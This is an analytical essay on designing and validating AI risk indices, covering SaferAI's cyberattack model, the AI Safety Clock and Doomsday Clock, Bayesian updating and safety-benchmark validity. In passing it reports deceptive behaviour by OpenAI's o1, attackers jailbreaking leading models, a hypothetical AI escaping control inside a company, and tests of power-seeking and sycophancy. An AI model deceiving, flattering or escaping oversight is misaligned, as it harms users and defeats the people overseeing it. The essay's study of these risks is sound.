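expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Even the baseline involves a lot of guesswork. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by starting from roughly 700 ransomware affiliates (criminals who use ransomware supplied by others) and assuming that 200 were gangs of the right kind. They then assumed that 40% of these attack small businesses, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. The two higher figures already depend on the assumption that about 10% of attempts succeed, so the three methods are not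 independent checks on each other.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances that each step succeeds. SaferAI splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. In the ransomware baseline, the initial break-in works 60% of the time, running malicious code 50%, and gaining administrator privileges 70%, each given that the earlier steps have worked. Multiplying the most likely values for the eight steps from the break-in to copying the data out gives about 8%. Small effects of AI can therefore compound. If AI raised the chance of each step by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, the product would more than double, to 17%.

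To estimate what AI adds, the researchers use *key risk indicators*, measurable signs that they tie the model's estimates to. After reviewing more than 20 benchmarks, they chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Models had not mastered either, and the researchers could rank the tasks in each by difficulty. They then asked experts questions such as how likely the gang would be to gain administrator privileges with an AI that could solve every task up to a given one in the ranking.

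Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, and made them again after a group discussion. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range.

The result is something like a lookup table. When a new model comes out, the builder finds the hardest tasks the model can solve and reads off the experts' estimates, without convening another panel. This is very useful for an index, which has to be updated much more often than anyone can assemble nine experts. The main weakness is that SaferAI relied on two hacking tests for everything, including steps such as deceiving employees, which neither test measures.

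### Multiplying uncertain numbers

In the example below, the first three baseline figures are SaferAI's rough estimates for the ransomware scenario. The damage figure and the whole "with AI" column are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
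| **Expected annual damage** | **$100 million** | **$270 million** | **2.7** |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the damage almost triples because the factors are multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and shows how much each factor contributes. In this example, the chance of success accounts for about 41% of the rise. SaferAI did this calculation for all nine scenarios and found that no factor consistently contributed the most, though attempts per attacker never did.

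The example so far uses only best guesses. Now let each of the four baseline factors be equally likely to be half its best guess or double it, independently of the others. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

| Factors at double | Chance | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | $6 million |
| One | 4 in 16 | $25 million |
| Two | 6 in 16 | $100 million |
| Three | 4 in 16 | $400 million |
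| Four | 1 in 16 | $1.6 billion |

The median is still $100 million, but the mean is $244 million because the high outcomes are much further from the median than the low ones. A builder who only multiplied the best guesses would miss this difference.

When factors can take any value in a range, nobody can list all the combinations, so a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This is called a *Monte Carlo simulation*. Murray and colleagues take all the values in one draw from the same expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together in the calculation.

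In the table, there is a 5 in 16 chance that expected annual damage is at least $400 million. This is the chance that the long-run average is that high, not the chance that next year's attacks will cost that much. A rare, enormous attack could make a single year far worse than the average, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

### What SaferAI's estimates showed

Murray and colleagues estimated that expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers used the best AI of late 2025, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Their estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved a lot since late 2025, so the estimates for the hypothetical AI may now be the better guide.

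Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. AI may hinder very skilled attackers, but there is also a statistical explanation. The estimates with AI often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean. In the 16-combination example, keeping every best guess but ignoring the uncertainty lowers the mean from $244 million to $100 million.

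These narrow ranges came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than Claude's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

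The human estimates have problems too. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. In the simulation that used the human estimates, a minority of very high draws largely determined the mean, and more than three quarters of the draws were below it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons within a scenario are probably more useful. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, ransomware gangs without AI fail more often at gaining administrator privileges than at spreading through the victim's network. With late-2025 AI, spreading becomes the harder step. A security team could use this shift to decide where to add defences, even if the dollar total were badly wrong.

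The most important omission for a risk index is safeguards. SaferAI assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities, on the grounds that determined people can still jailbreak even the leading models, so its estimate would stay the same if developers made their models ten times harder to jailbreak. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting access. If each gang in the example had a one in five chance of access, expected damage would be about $134 million instead of $270 million. A builder could update that factor from tests of safeguards.

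### Whether to ask for the total directly

Experts could also estimate the annual damage directly. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter argued that this would be more accurate, because experts would account for things that SaferAI's chain leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and treat the factors as independent.

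The independence assumption can matter quite a lot. In the 16-combination example, if the number of attackers doubles whenever the chance of success doubles, and halves whenever it halves, mean damage rises from $244 million to $332 million. Better defences would lower the mean.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may be imagining different attacks without realising it. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question improved estimates. But it conceded that it did not know whether multiplying the parts back together cancels the benefit of asking narrower questions.

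The commenter also objected to SaferAI's point that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, and this objection seems right. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the builder has settled that disagreement by choosing the model. Still, unlike a single total, the chain of steps can show which step to defend. A builder could ask the same experts for the total before they see the chain, which adds only one question. If the two totals differ tenfold, readers should know. SaferAI says it would like to use both approaches but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

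### Cost, coverage and guesswork

Forecast indices take much less time and money to start than causal models. A workshop can choose the questions in a day or so, and a platform's existing forecasters can answer them. SaferAI used human experts for one scenario, which cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, nine scenarios would cost $90,000, and few people know enough about both AI and cyberattacks to take part.

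Both approaches can be transparent, since a builder can publish every question, weight and estimate. An index of eight questions is easier to check than a model with dozens of factors, though Metaculus's longer indices, with 21 questions on the spread of AI and 40 on threats to American democracy, lose some of this advantage. But someone who wants to know what would lower the number will learn more from the causal model, if its structure is roughly right. In a forecast index, the effect of an audit law on the number depends on a weight the builder chose.

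Both approaches rely on experts' guesses, though at different points. An index built from forecasts depends on unchecked judgement in the choice of questions and weights, but the forecasts themselves are eventually checked against events. In SaferAI's model, the units determine how the factors combine, so no one has to choose weights, but almost every factor is a guess. SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with data on real incidents. In one small test of its review process, it sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. Murray and colleagues report that the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging about the baseline estimates, but nobody could run the same test on the estimates of AI's added effect, because no one knows the right answers.

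Forecasts cover unforeseen harms better than causal models do. A question about whether AI will cause any event with over $100 billion in damage resolves yes however AI causes the damage, while a causal model covers only the routes its builders thought of. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios involves a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, so an index that added them up would leave out damage from worms. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, models that harm separately. They surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters about a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the necessary exploits. In that world, the median estimate of expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median probability of a worm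 attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 also roughly tripled. Such a probability shows the risk of rare, very large events, which an average does not show separately.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is a related proposal for making causal models cover more of the ways AI could cause harm. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their assumptions in a workbook that produces a report card. Murray and colleagues consider this way of choosing scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

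Wisakanto and colleagues also avoid precise probabilities. Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that each cover roughly an order of magnitude. This avoids implying more precision than limited data can support, but a risk can double without leaving its band, so the method is better suited to deciding which risks need attention than to tracking quarterly changes.

The nuclear precedent offers some support for publishing rough numbers. The first study to apply such methods systematically to reactors, in 1975, was heavily criticized, and the American regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island soon followed much the same pattern. The precedent is weaker for AI because engineers can break a reactor into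 components with known failure rates, while an AI system, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, may itself find ways to fail that its designers didn't anticipate.

A builder could also use forecasts to check a causal model. One of SaferAI's models predicts that, once AI masters BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. Forecasters could predict those firms' counts for a set date, with and without seeing the model's estimate. The counts wouldn't isolate AI's effect, because gangs and defences also change for other reasons. But if the counts didn't rise, SaferAI would have good reason to revise that part of the model.

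## Updating the reading

An index's maintainers need a rule for how new evidence changes its reading. They can leave the decision to a panel, as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* does with the Doomsday Clock. They can apply a fixed formula to new data, as the Center for AI Safety does when it tests another model. Or they can let the reading change with forecasts, as Metaculus does.

The same news changes these readings at different times. Suppose a company announces in March that a model due out in June can break into computers by itself. Forecasters can react within hours, or as early as February if they hear a rumour. The formula's result doesn't change until testers get the model in June. A panel that meets in the autumn reacts last, but by then it knows whether anyone has used the model in an attack.

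It can be reasonable for an index to update slowly. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* notes that the clock didn't move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight, after a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The clock was useless to anyone deciding whether to leave Washington during the crisis, but a reading that jumped and fell back within two weeks might not have been much better for someone planning a decade of arms control. A builder should therefore find out how quickly users have to act before choosing a rule for updating the index.

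### The AI Safety Clock's five readings

IMD's researchers have moved the AI Safety Clock four times since its launch, always towards midnight.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Reasons IMD gave | Minutes lost per month since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models, early AI agents, little ability to act in the physical world | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | Open-source models, agents that can operate a computer, competition in chips, military partnerships, deceptive behaviour by OpenAI's o1, a vetoed safety bill in California, expected deregulation under Trump | About 1 |
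| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek's, more agents, massive American and Chinese investment, deregulation, companies turning from safety to products | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models, agents across whole companies, AI weapons, humanoid robots, the US AI Action Plan | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, agents in Microsoft's and Google's software, robots at work in factories, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy | 0.3 |

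The last column is calculated from the dates. The September 2025 move came seven months after the previous one, so the clock was losing fewer minutes per month than before. IMD nevertheless called the move the biggest leap yet, and wrote that the nine minutes lost in the first year highlighted an "accelerating pace of risk escalation". The rate has fallen further since, and IMD's website still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026.

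In March 2026, IMD also noted some good news: the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue, and the American standards agency NIST had started work on rules for AI agents. IMD gave only the net result, so the two minutes could be five minutes of bad news less three of good news, or two minutes of bad news with no credit for the good.

### Inputs without a rule

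IMD lists its inputs as manual research, expert opinion and a proprietary dashboard that follows over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD (2024) gave the same two counts when it announced the clock, and they were still on its website two years later. IMD has probably not updated the counts, since the site's Q&A still gives the reading as 29 minutes and still lists the Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as a promising effort at regulation.

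IMD publishes no weights for these inputs or for its three dimensions (sophistication, autonomy and execution), and no rule for turning evidence into minutes. It does report the direction of some effects, saying in *AI on the brink* (2024) that the AI Act pushed the clock back and the Californian veto moved it forward. At that time the clock had only ever shown 29 minutes, so these effects must have occurred within IMD's assessment, where outsiders couldn't see how large they were.

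Michael Wade, the IMD professor who created the AI Safety Clock, wrote in TIME that his warning was "based on hard data" (*I Launched the AI Safety Clock*). He may well have hard data on each of the clock's three dimensions. But without a rule for turning the data into a reading, another team with the same 3,470 feeds could have started the clock at 40 minutes or at 12.

The keepers' interests also matter more when their rule is secret. Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* objected that Tonomus, a subsidiary of the Saudi development project Neom, funded Wade's position. Gizmodo offered no evidence that the money affected the reading, and IMD says its authors write with academic freedom. If IMD published its rule, readers could check for such influence themselves.

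### Running out of minutes

When IMD first moved the clock, it explained that the scale runs from 11 p.m. to midnight (IMD, 2024). At launch, 31 of those 60 minutes had passed, which is why Wade could write that the world was "about halfway there".

The clock lost another 11 minutes over roughly the next 18 months. At that pace, the remaining 18 minutes would run out in about 29 months, around August 2028. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. The monthly pace has fallen with every move, and if the average pace had held, the clock would have shown between 14 and 15 minutes in early September 2026 instead of 18.

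The calculation does show that the scale has little room left. InfoKomputer's *AI Safety Clock Risiko Ancaman AI IMD Serukan Ketatkan Regulasi* reports that Wade divides risk into four phases (low, medium, high and critical) and said at launch that the world was passing from medium to high. IMD hasn't assigned minutes to the phases, so readers can't tell how close 18 minutes is to critical, or what IMD would do if the clock reached two minutes and the news kept getting worse.

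One solution is to have each move remove a share of the remaining minutes. The fall from 29 minutes to 18 removed 38%. If the clock lost the same share every 18 months, it would show about 11 minutes in September 2027 and 7 in March 2029, and it would never reach midnight. The disadvantage is that a minute would represent a bigger change near midnight than it did at 29 minutes, and the keepers would have to explain this every time they moved the hand.

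### How the Doomsday Clock moves

The *Bulletin* has already had this problem. In January 2016, with the Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* asked whether its keepers would soon have to move it in seconds. They moved it to two and a half minutes in 2017, two minutes in 2018 and 100 seconds in 2020, which UChicago News noted was the first reading in seconds alone. The clock went to 90 seconds in 2023 and 89 in 2025. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* announced the current setting of 85 seconds on January 27, 2026.

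The last four moves of the Doomsday Clock were 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds. When it moved by one second, its keepers said even that should count as a sign of extreme danger. That may be fair so close to midnight, but it means readers learn how worried to be from the statement, not from the size of the move.

The starting point was also arbitrary. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the hand at seven minutes to midnight for a magazine cover in 1947 because, in her words, "it suited my eye". Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, then decided each move himself after talking to scientists and officials. A board of experts took over when he died in 1973, and the Science and Security Board has had that role since 2008. According to the *Bulletin*'s account, reproduced in Sam Heydt's *Doomsday Clock* (2022), the board meets twice a year and consults a second board that includes Nobel laureates.

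Unlike IMD's clock, the Doomsday Clock has moved in both directions. By 2022 it had gone back eight times and forward sixteen, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, and it has gone forward three times since. The reasons given in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* show that five of the eight backward moves followed arms control treaties. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals. The forward moves often followed new weapons, such as the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and India's first nuclear test in 1974. People who want to turn the Doomsday Clock back can therefore see what has worked before.

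### The case for judgement

The *Bulletin* says it sets the Doomsday Clock without a formula. Rachel Bronson, then its president, told The Walrus that the board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. In a 2021 interview reprinted in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), she said the experts have to set nuance aside and say whether things are getting better, worse or staying the same. She argued that only debate can bring together dangers as different as nuclear war, climate change and bioengineering, because a specialist in one may know little about the others.

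A *Bulletin* text reposted on the website Middle East Transparent compares the board to a doctor making a diagnosis, who looks at lab tests and X-rays but also considers things that are harder to measure, such as what the patient's family says.

This is a reasonable defence of using judgement to choose the direction. A formula written in 1985 would probably have counted warheads and missed the collapse of the Soviet bloc, which the *Bulletin* treated as a large reduction in danger. It is a weaker defence of the size of each move, because judging that things are "better, worse or the same" doesn't determine whether to move the clock by 20 seconds or by one. The comparison with doctors is also too generous, because doctors often learn within weeks whether a diagnosis was right, while the board has never seen the event it warns about and so has had little chance to learn from its mistakes.

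Judgement can also be inconsistent without anyone noticing. In 2010 the *Bulletin* moved the clock back, partly because countries at the Copenhagen climate conference had agreed to limit warming to two degrees. In January 2016, a month after the Paris climate agreement and when a new nuclear deal with Iran was in place, it left the clock where it was. *Scientific American* described the keepers' attitude to Paris as wait-and-see, because the agreement consisted mostly of promises; the same was true of the Copenhagen agreement. The board may have had good reasons, such as the modernisation of nuclear arsenals, but the *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, told *Scientific American* that the *Bulletin* does not reveal exactly how the board decides.

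### How far one piece of evidence should move a probability

If the reading is a probability, Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move it. The people updating it need the probability before the evidence, called the *prior*, and the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

A panel might give a prior of 5% to the claim that some public AI model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A laboratory then reports that novices with a model completed a difficult step. The panel thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it's false, since the novices might have been lucky or the step easier than it looked. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.

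In 1,000 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 50 and false in 950. The report would appear in 30 of the 50 and in 190 of the 950. It would therefore appear 220 times, and the claim would be true in 30 of those, or 13.6%. Odds make the sum shorter:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. The evidence has nearly tripled the probability, but the claim is still probably false.

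This method still requires judgement, because someone has to estimate the ratio. A panellist who thinks it is 2 gets 9.5%, and one who thinks it is 5 gets 20.8%. But they know that they disagree about the ratio, whereas two people arguing over whether to move a clock by two minutes or four may not know why they disagree. Ideally, panellists should write down their ratios before the laboratory publishes, since almost any result can look predictable afterwards.

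The panel also has to update on reassuring results. If the novices had failed, the probability would have dropped to 2.6%, because failure is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (40% against 80%). Before the study, the panel expects a 22% chance of a rise to 13.6% and a 78% chance of a fall to 2.6%, which average to the original 5% when weighted by those chances. An index that rises after alarming studies but doesn't fall after reassuring ones will therefore drift upwards even if the danger doesn't change.

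An estimate of the chance of harm by a fixed date should also fall as time passes quietly, because less time is left. For example, if the chance of an attack by the end of 2030 is 5%, spread evenly over five years, it should fall to about 4% after one year without an attack or other news.

For the same reason, a panel that expects to raise its probability next year should raise it now. In September 2025, IMD wrote that the hands of its clock were likely to keep moving forward without stronger safeguards. If the clock measures the probability of a catastrophe, IMD should have moved it at once by the amount it expected. If it measures what AI can do today, IMD made no mistake, since capabilities can rise predictably. People who maintain an index can't know which case applies until they decide what its number means.

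### Counting one event twice

If a newspaper writes about the laboratory's study a week later, the panel should not change its estimate. The article is almost certain to appear once the study is out, whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the panel multiplied the odds by 3 again, they would become 9 to 19 and the probability 32%. If it multiplied by 3 five times in all for the same study, the probability would be 93%.

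An index that draws on thousands of news feeds is especially exposed to this error, because a dramatic event can produce hundreds of stories. The panel can avoid it by filing every report under the event it describes and counting only what each new report adds to the earlier ones. A second laboratory that repeats the study with different novices adds some evidence. But if it uses the first laboratory's test, it may repeat the same mistakes, so the panel might give it a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. That would raise the probability from 13.6% to 19.1%.

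IMD's explanations suggest that it may have counted several developments twice. One reason it gave for the December 2024 move was that a retired general had joined OpenAI's board, but this happened in June, three months before the launch, so the first reading should already have included it. IMD counted expected American deregulation in December 2024 and actual deregulation in February 2025. In March 2026 it again mentioned that Trump had revoked Biden's AI safety orders on his first day in office, fourteen months earlier. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents had crossed "from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and six months later it used the same words to describe the period's most defining shift.

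This doesn't prove that IMD counted anything twice. Companies did release many new agents between the two updates, and the older events may be included only as background. If IMD listed the reasons for each move, readers wouldn't have to guess.

News that the keepers expected is a subtler case. Bronson told The Walrus that the board did not move the Doomsday Clock when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because its earlier decision already accounted for the rising tensions. In January 2023 the board moved the clock ten seconds, largely because of the war. Both decisions can be right if the war turned out worse than the board had expected, but checking that would require a record of the board's expectations.

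### Breaks in a series

A series has a break when a change in how something is measured makes earlier and later readings no longer comparable. Concordia AI's move to version 2.0 of its platform may have caused one. The Doomsday Clock has a larger break, because its board first took climate change into account in 2007 and later added other technologies. Bronson said that in 2018 the board thought things were as dangerous as in 1953, when the clock also stood at two minutes to midnight. But the 1953 reading covered only nuclear weapons, so the danger of nuclear war could have been much lower in 2018 even though the clock showed the same time.

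Formula indices often become misleading when models score near the top of a test and the maintainers drop it. Suppose an index averages five tests, on which the best model scores 90, 88, 85, 40 and 30. The reading is about 67. If the maintainers drop the three tests that have become too easy, the reading falls to 35, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

To connect the two versions, the keepers can run both for a while and compare the results. In this invented example, they run both in the second and third quarters.

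| Quarter | Old version | New version | Linked by level | Linked by level and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | – | 27 | 15 |
| Second | 62 | 25 | 31 | 25 |
| Third | 66 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Fourth | – | 43 | 43 | 43 |

The simplest way to link the two versions is to match their levels in the third quarter. The old version is 31 points higher in that quarter, so the index's maintainers subtract 31 from every old reading. The linked series then rises by 4, 4 and 8 points, as if progress had doubled in the fourth quarter.

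The other way to link the two versions also rescales the old scores so that both versions rise by the same amount over the same period. Between the second and third quarters, the old version rose by 4 points and the new one by 10 for the same models, so one old point is worth 2.5 new ones. The linked series then rises by 10, 10 and 8 points, and progress seems to have slowed slightly. The apparent doubling came from joining a less sensitive measure to a more sensitive one.

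Matching the steps is better here, but two quarters are not much data to base it on. If the new version had shown 29 in the second quarter instead of 25, an old point would equal only 1.5 new ones, and the linked value for the first quarter would be 23 instead of 15. An overlap of a year or more would make the link more reliable. Better still, if the old models are still available, the keepers can run the new tests on them and avoid the need for a link.

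Panels can overlap too, with departing and new members all rating the same quarter. If the keepers reword a question, half of the panel can answer each wording. But overlap can't make old and new readings comparable if the index changes what it measures. For the Doomsday Clock, the board would have had to keep a separate reading for nuclear danger alone.

### An update log

Keepers can prevent most of these problems by recording each change when they make it. This log is an invented example for the claim about novices and viruses, with a panel of nine.

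| Date | Evidence | Change | Dissent | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Laboratory A: novices with a model completed a difficult step | 5% to 13.6% (ratio 3) | Two panellists used a ratio of 2, giving 9.5% | A larger study finds no advantage over novices with only the internet |
| March 10 | Eleven news stories about Laboratory A's study | None; same event | None | – |
| June 2 | Laboratory B repeated the result with the same test | 13.6% to 19.1% (ratio 1.5) | One panellist wanted no change because the test was the same | Either laboratory finds a fault in the test |
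| September 1 | Laboratory C: novices failed at the next step | 19.1% to 10.6% (ratio 0.5) | Three panellists said the novices had too little time | Novices succeed when they have twice as long |
| October 1 | Version 2: the claim now covers bacteria as well as viruses | Old claim stays at 10.6%; new claim starts at 14% | One panellist preferred separate claims | – |

The keepers can use the ratios to undo an entry. If Laboratory A withdraws its study, they divide the odds by 3, which lowers the probability of the old claim from 10.6% to 3.8%. They then have to reconsider the June entry, because the panel chose the ratio of 1.5 assuming that Laboratory A's result was sound. They should add these corrections as new entries without changing the old ones, so that readers can see what the index showed at the time.

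A panel that sets a clock or a grade can keep the same log without the ratios. IMD already publishes the date, evidence and size of each move, but it doesn't publish dissent, and its account of what could come next is one-sided. The March 2026 update lists several developments that could bring the clock closer to midnight, such as AI models that coordinate with one another, and its closing question is only whether the clock will stabilise or move closer. A useful entry would include something that would move the clock back to 20 minutes to midnight, such as a law requiring outside testing of AI agents before companies let them run critical infrastructure.

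## Testing whether the index tracks danger

An index can have a clear formula and a careful update log and still measure the wrong thing. Its builder can run four tests for this, listed roughly in order of difficulty: whether the index covers the harm it names, whether it agrees with independent measures of that harm, whether it distinguishes known safe cases from known dangerous ones, and whether it changes before harmful events occur.

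Social scientists treat these as kinds of *validity*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, uses *content validity* to mean coverage. *Convergent validity* means that a score agrees with measures of similar things, and *discriminant validity* means that it differs from measures of other things. *Predictive validity* applies to claims about the future. Reliability is separate, because a test can give the same score every time and still leave out most of the harm.

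### Coverage

An index builder who has mapped the steps to each harm can use that map to find what the index leaves out. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. In the invented case of the twenty groups, theft of a model raised the risk sixteenfold, so the missing information is a serious gap in any index of misuse. The institute also acknowledges that its Current Harms domain leaves out wrongful deaths and AI-associated psychosis, among other harms that are difficult to compare across companies.

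IMD's clock seems to have better coverage, because its three dimensions and its review of regulation include most of what could lead to uncontrolled AGI. But it relies largely on news and published reports, so IMD would not learn that an AI system had escaped control inside a company unless the company or a journalist reported it.

### Tests with the same label can disagree

Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, grouped by the property each benchmark is meant to measure. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same property consistently ranked models in similar orders. Among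 benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

One explanation is that "safety" covers several unrelated traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to the ability measured by TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. An average of such scores can still be useful, but replacing one safety test with another of the same label will probably change the ranking.

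Test results can also agree because of how the tests are scored rather than what they measure. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did, especially when another AI model graded the answers.

Small samples make it harder to judge whether an index tracks danger. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of agent safety. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, while AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. With seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, it was 0.02. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The Future of Life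 Institute rates only nine companies, so a correlation between its scores and another index's could be just as misleading.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety test can also turn out to measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted combination of twelve ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. It then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on safety tests, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

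| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Machiavelli | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

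A developer could raise its scores on the first three tests just by training a larger model, and then present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on the last two tests.

Ren and several other researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose Risk Index now includes Machiavelli and a test of overconfidence. Their results partly answer the objection that overconfidence scores improve automatically as models get more accurate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was only 0.20. But the Risk Index uses much harder questions, so its overconfidence scores could still depend heavily on accuracy. The center could settle whether they do by publishing the correlation for current models.

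Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. (For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was negative.) Their main findings held for models from before and after October 2024. One of their examples is BBQ, often the only bias test that developers report for new models. A model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asked who is strong. The answer "John" could reflect sexism or a failure to recognise that the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer.

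The choice of metric also affects the correlation. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, so a valid test of accidents should partly follow capability. But this makes it hard for the index's builder to decide how much credit the developer's safety work deserves. One solution is to publish each model's safety score next to the typical score for its capability. Suppose models with a capability score of 50 typically score 60 for safety, and models with a capability score of 70 typically score 80. A model that scores 70 for capability and 82 for safety is only 2 points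 safer than expected, while one that scores 50 and 70 is 10 points safer than expected. The first model may still cause fewer accidents, but the second model's score is better evidence of safety work.

### Why agreement between AI indices proves little

In late 2025, the main AI indices broadly agreed on which developers were doing best. The table compares Concordia AI's results with the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which used evidence up to November 8.

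| Developer | Concordia AI's Risk Index, third quarter of 2025 | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low in all four domains | C+ |
| OpenAI | Low in all four domains | C+ |
| xAI | Rising sharply in loss of control | D |
| DeepSeek | Early rise, then a fall, in the three misuse domains | D |
| Alibaba | Early rise, then a fall, in the three misuse domains | D- |

The Center for AI Safety also ranked an Anthropic model first. But it ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro ninth, while the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind third. These results may not conflict, because a company can place lower in a ranking of models when its rivals each have several models above it. The institute ranked xAI fourth, although Concordia AI found that Grok's loss-of-control risk had risen. The indices also cover different models, because the institute stopped collecting evidence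 before Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

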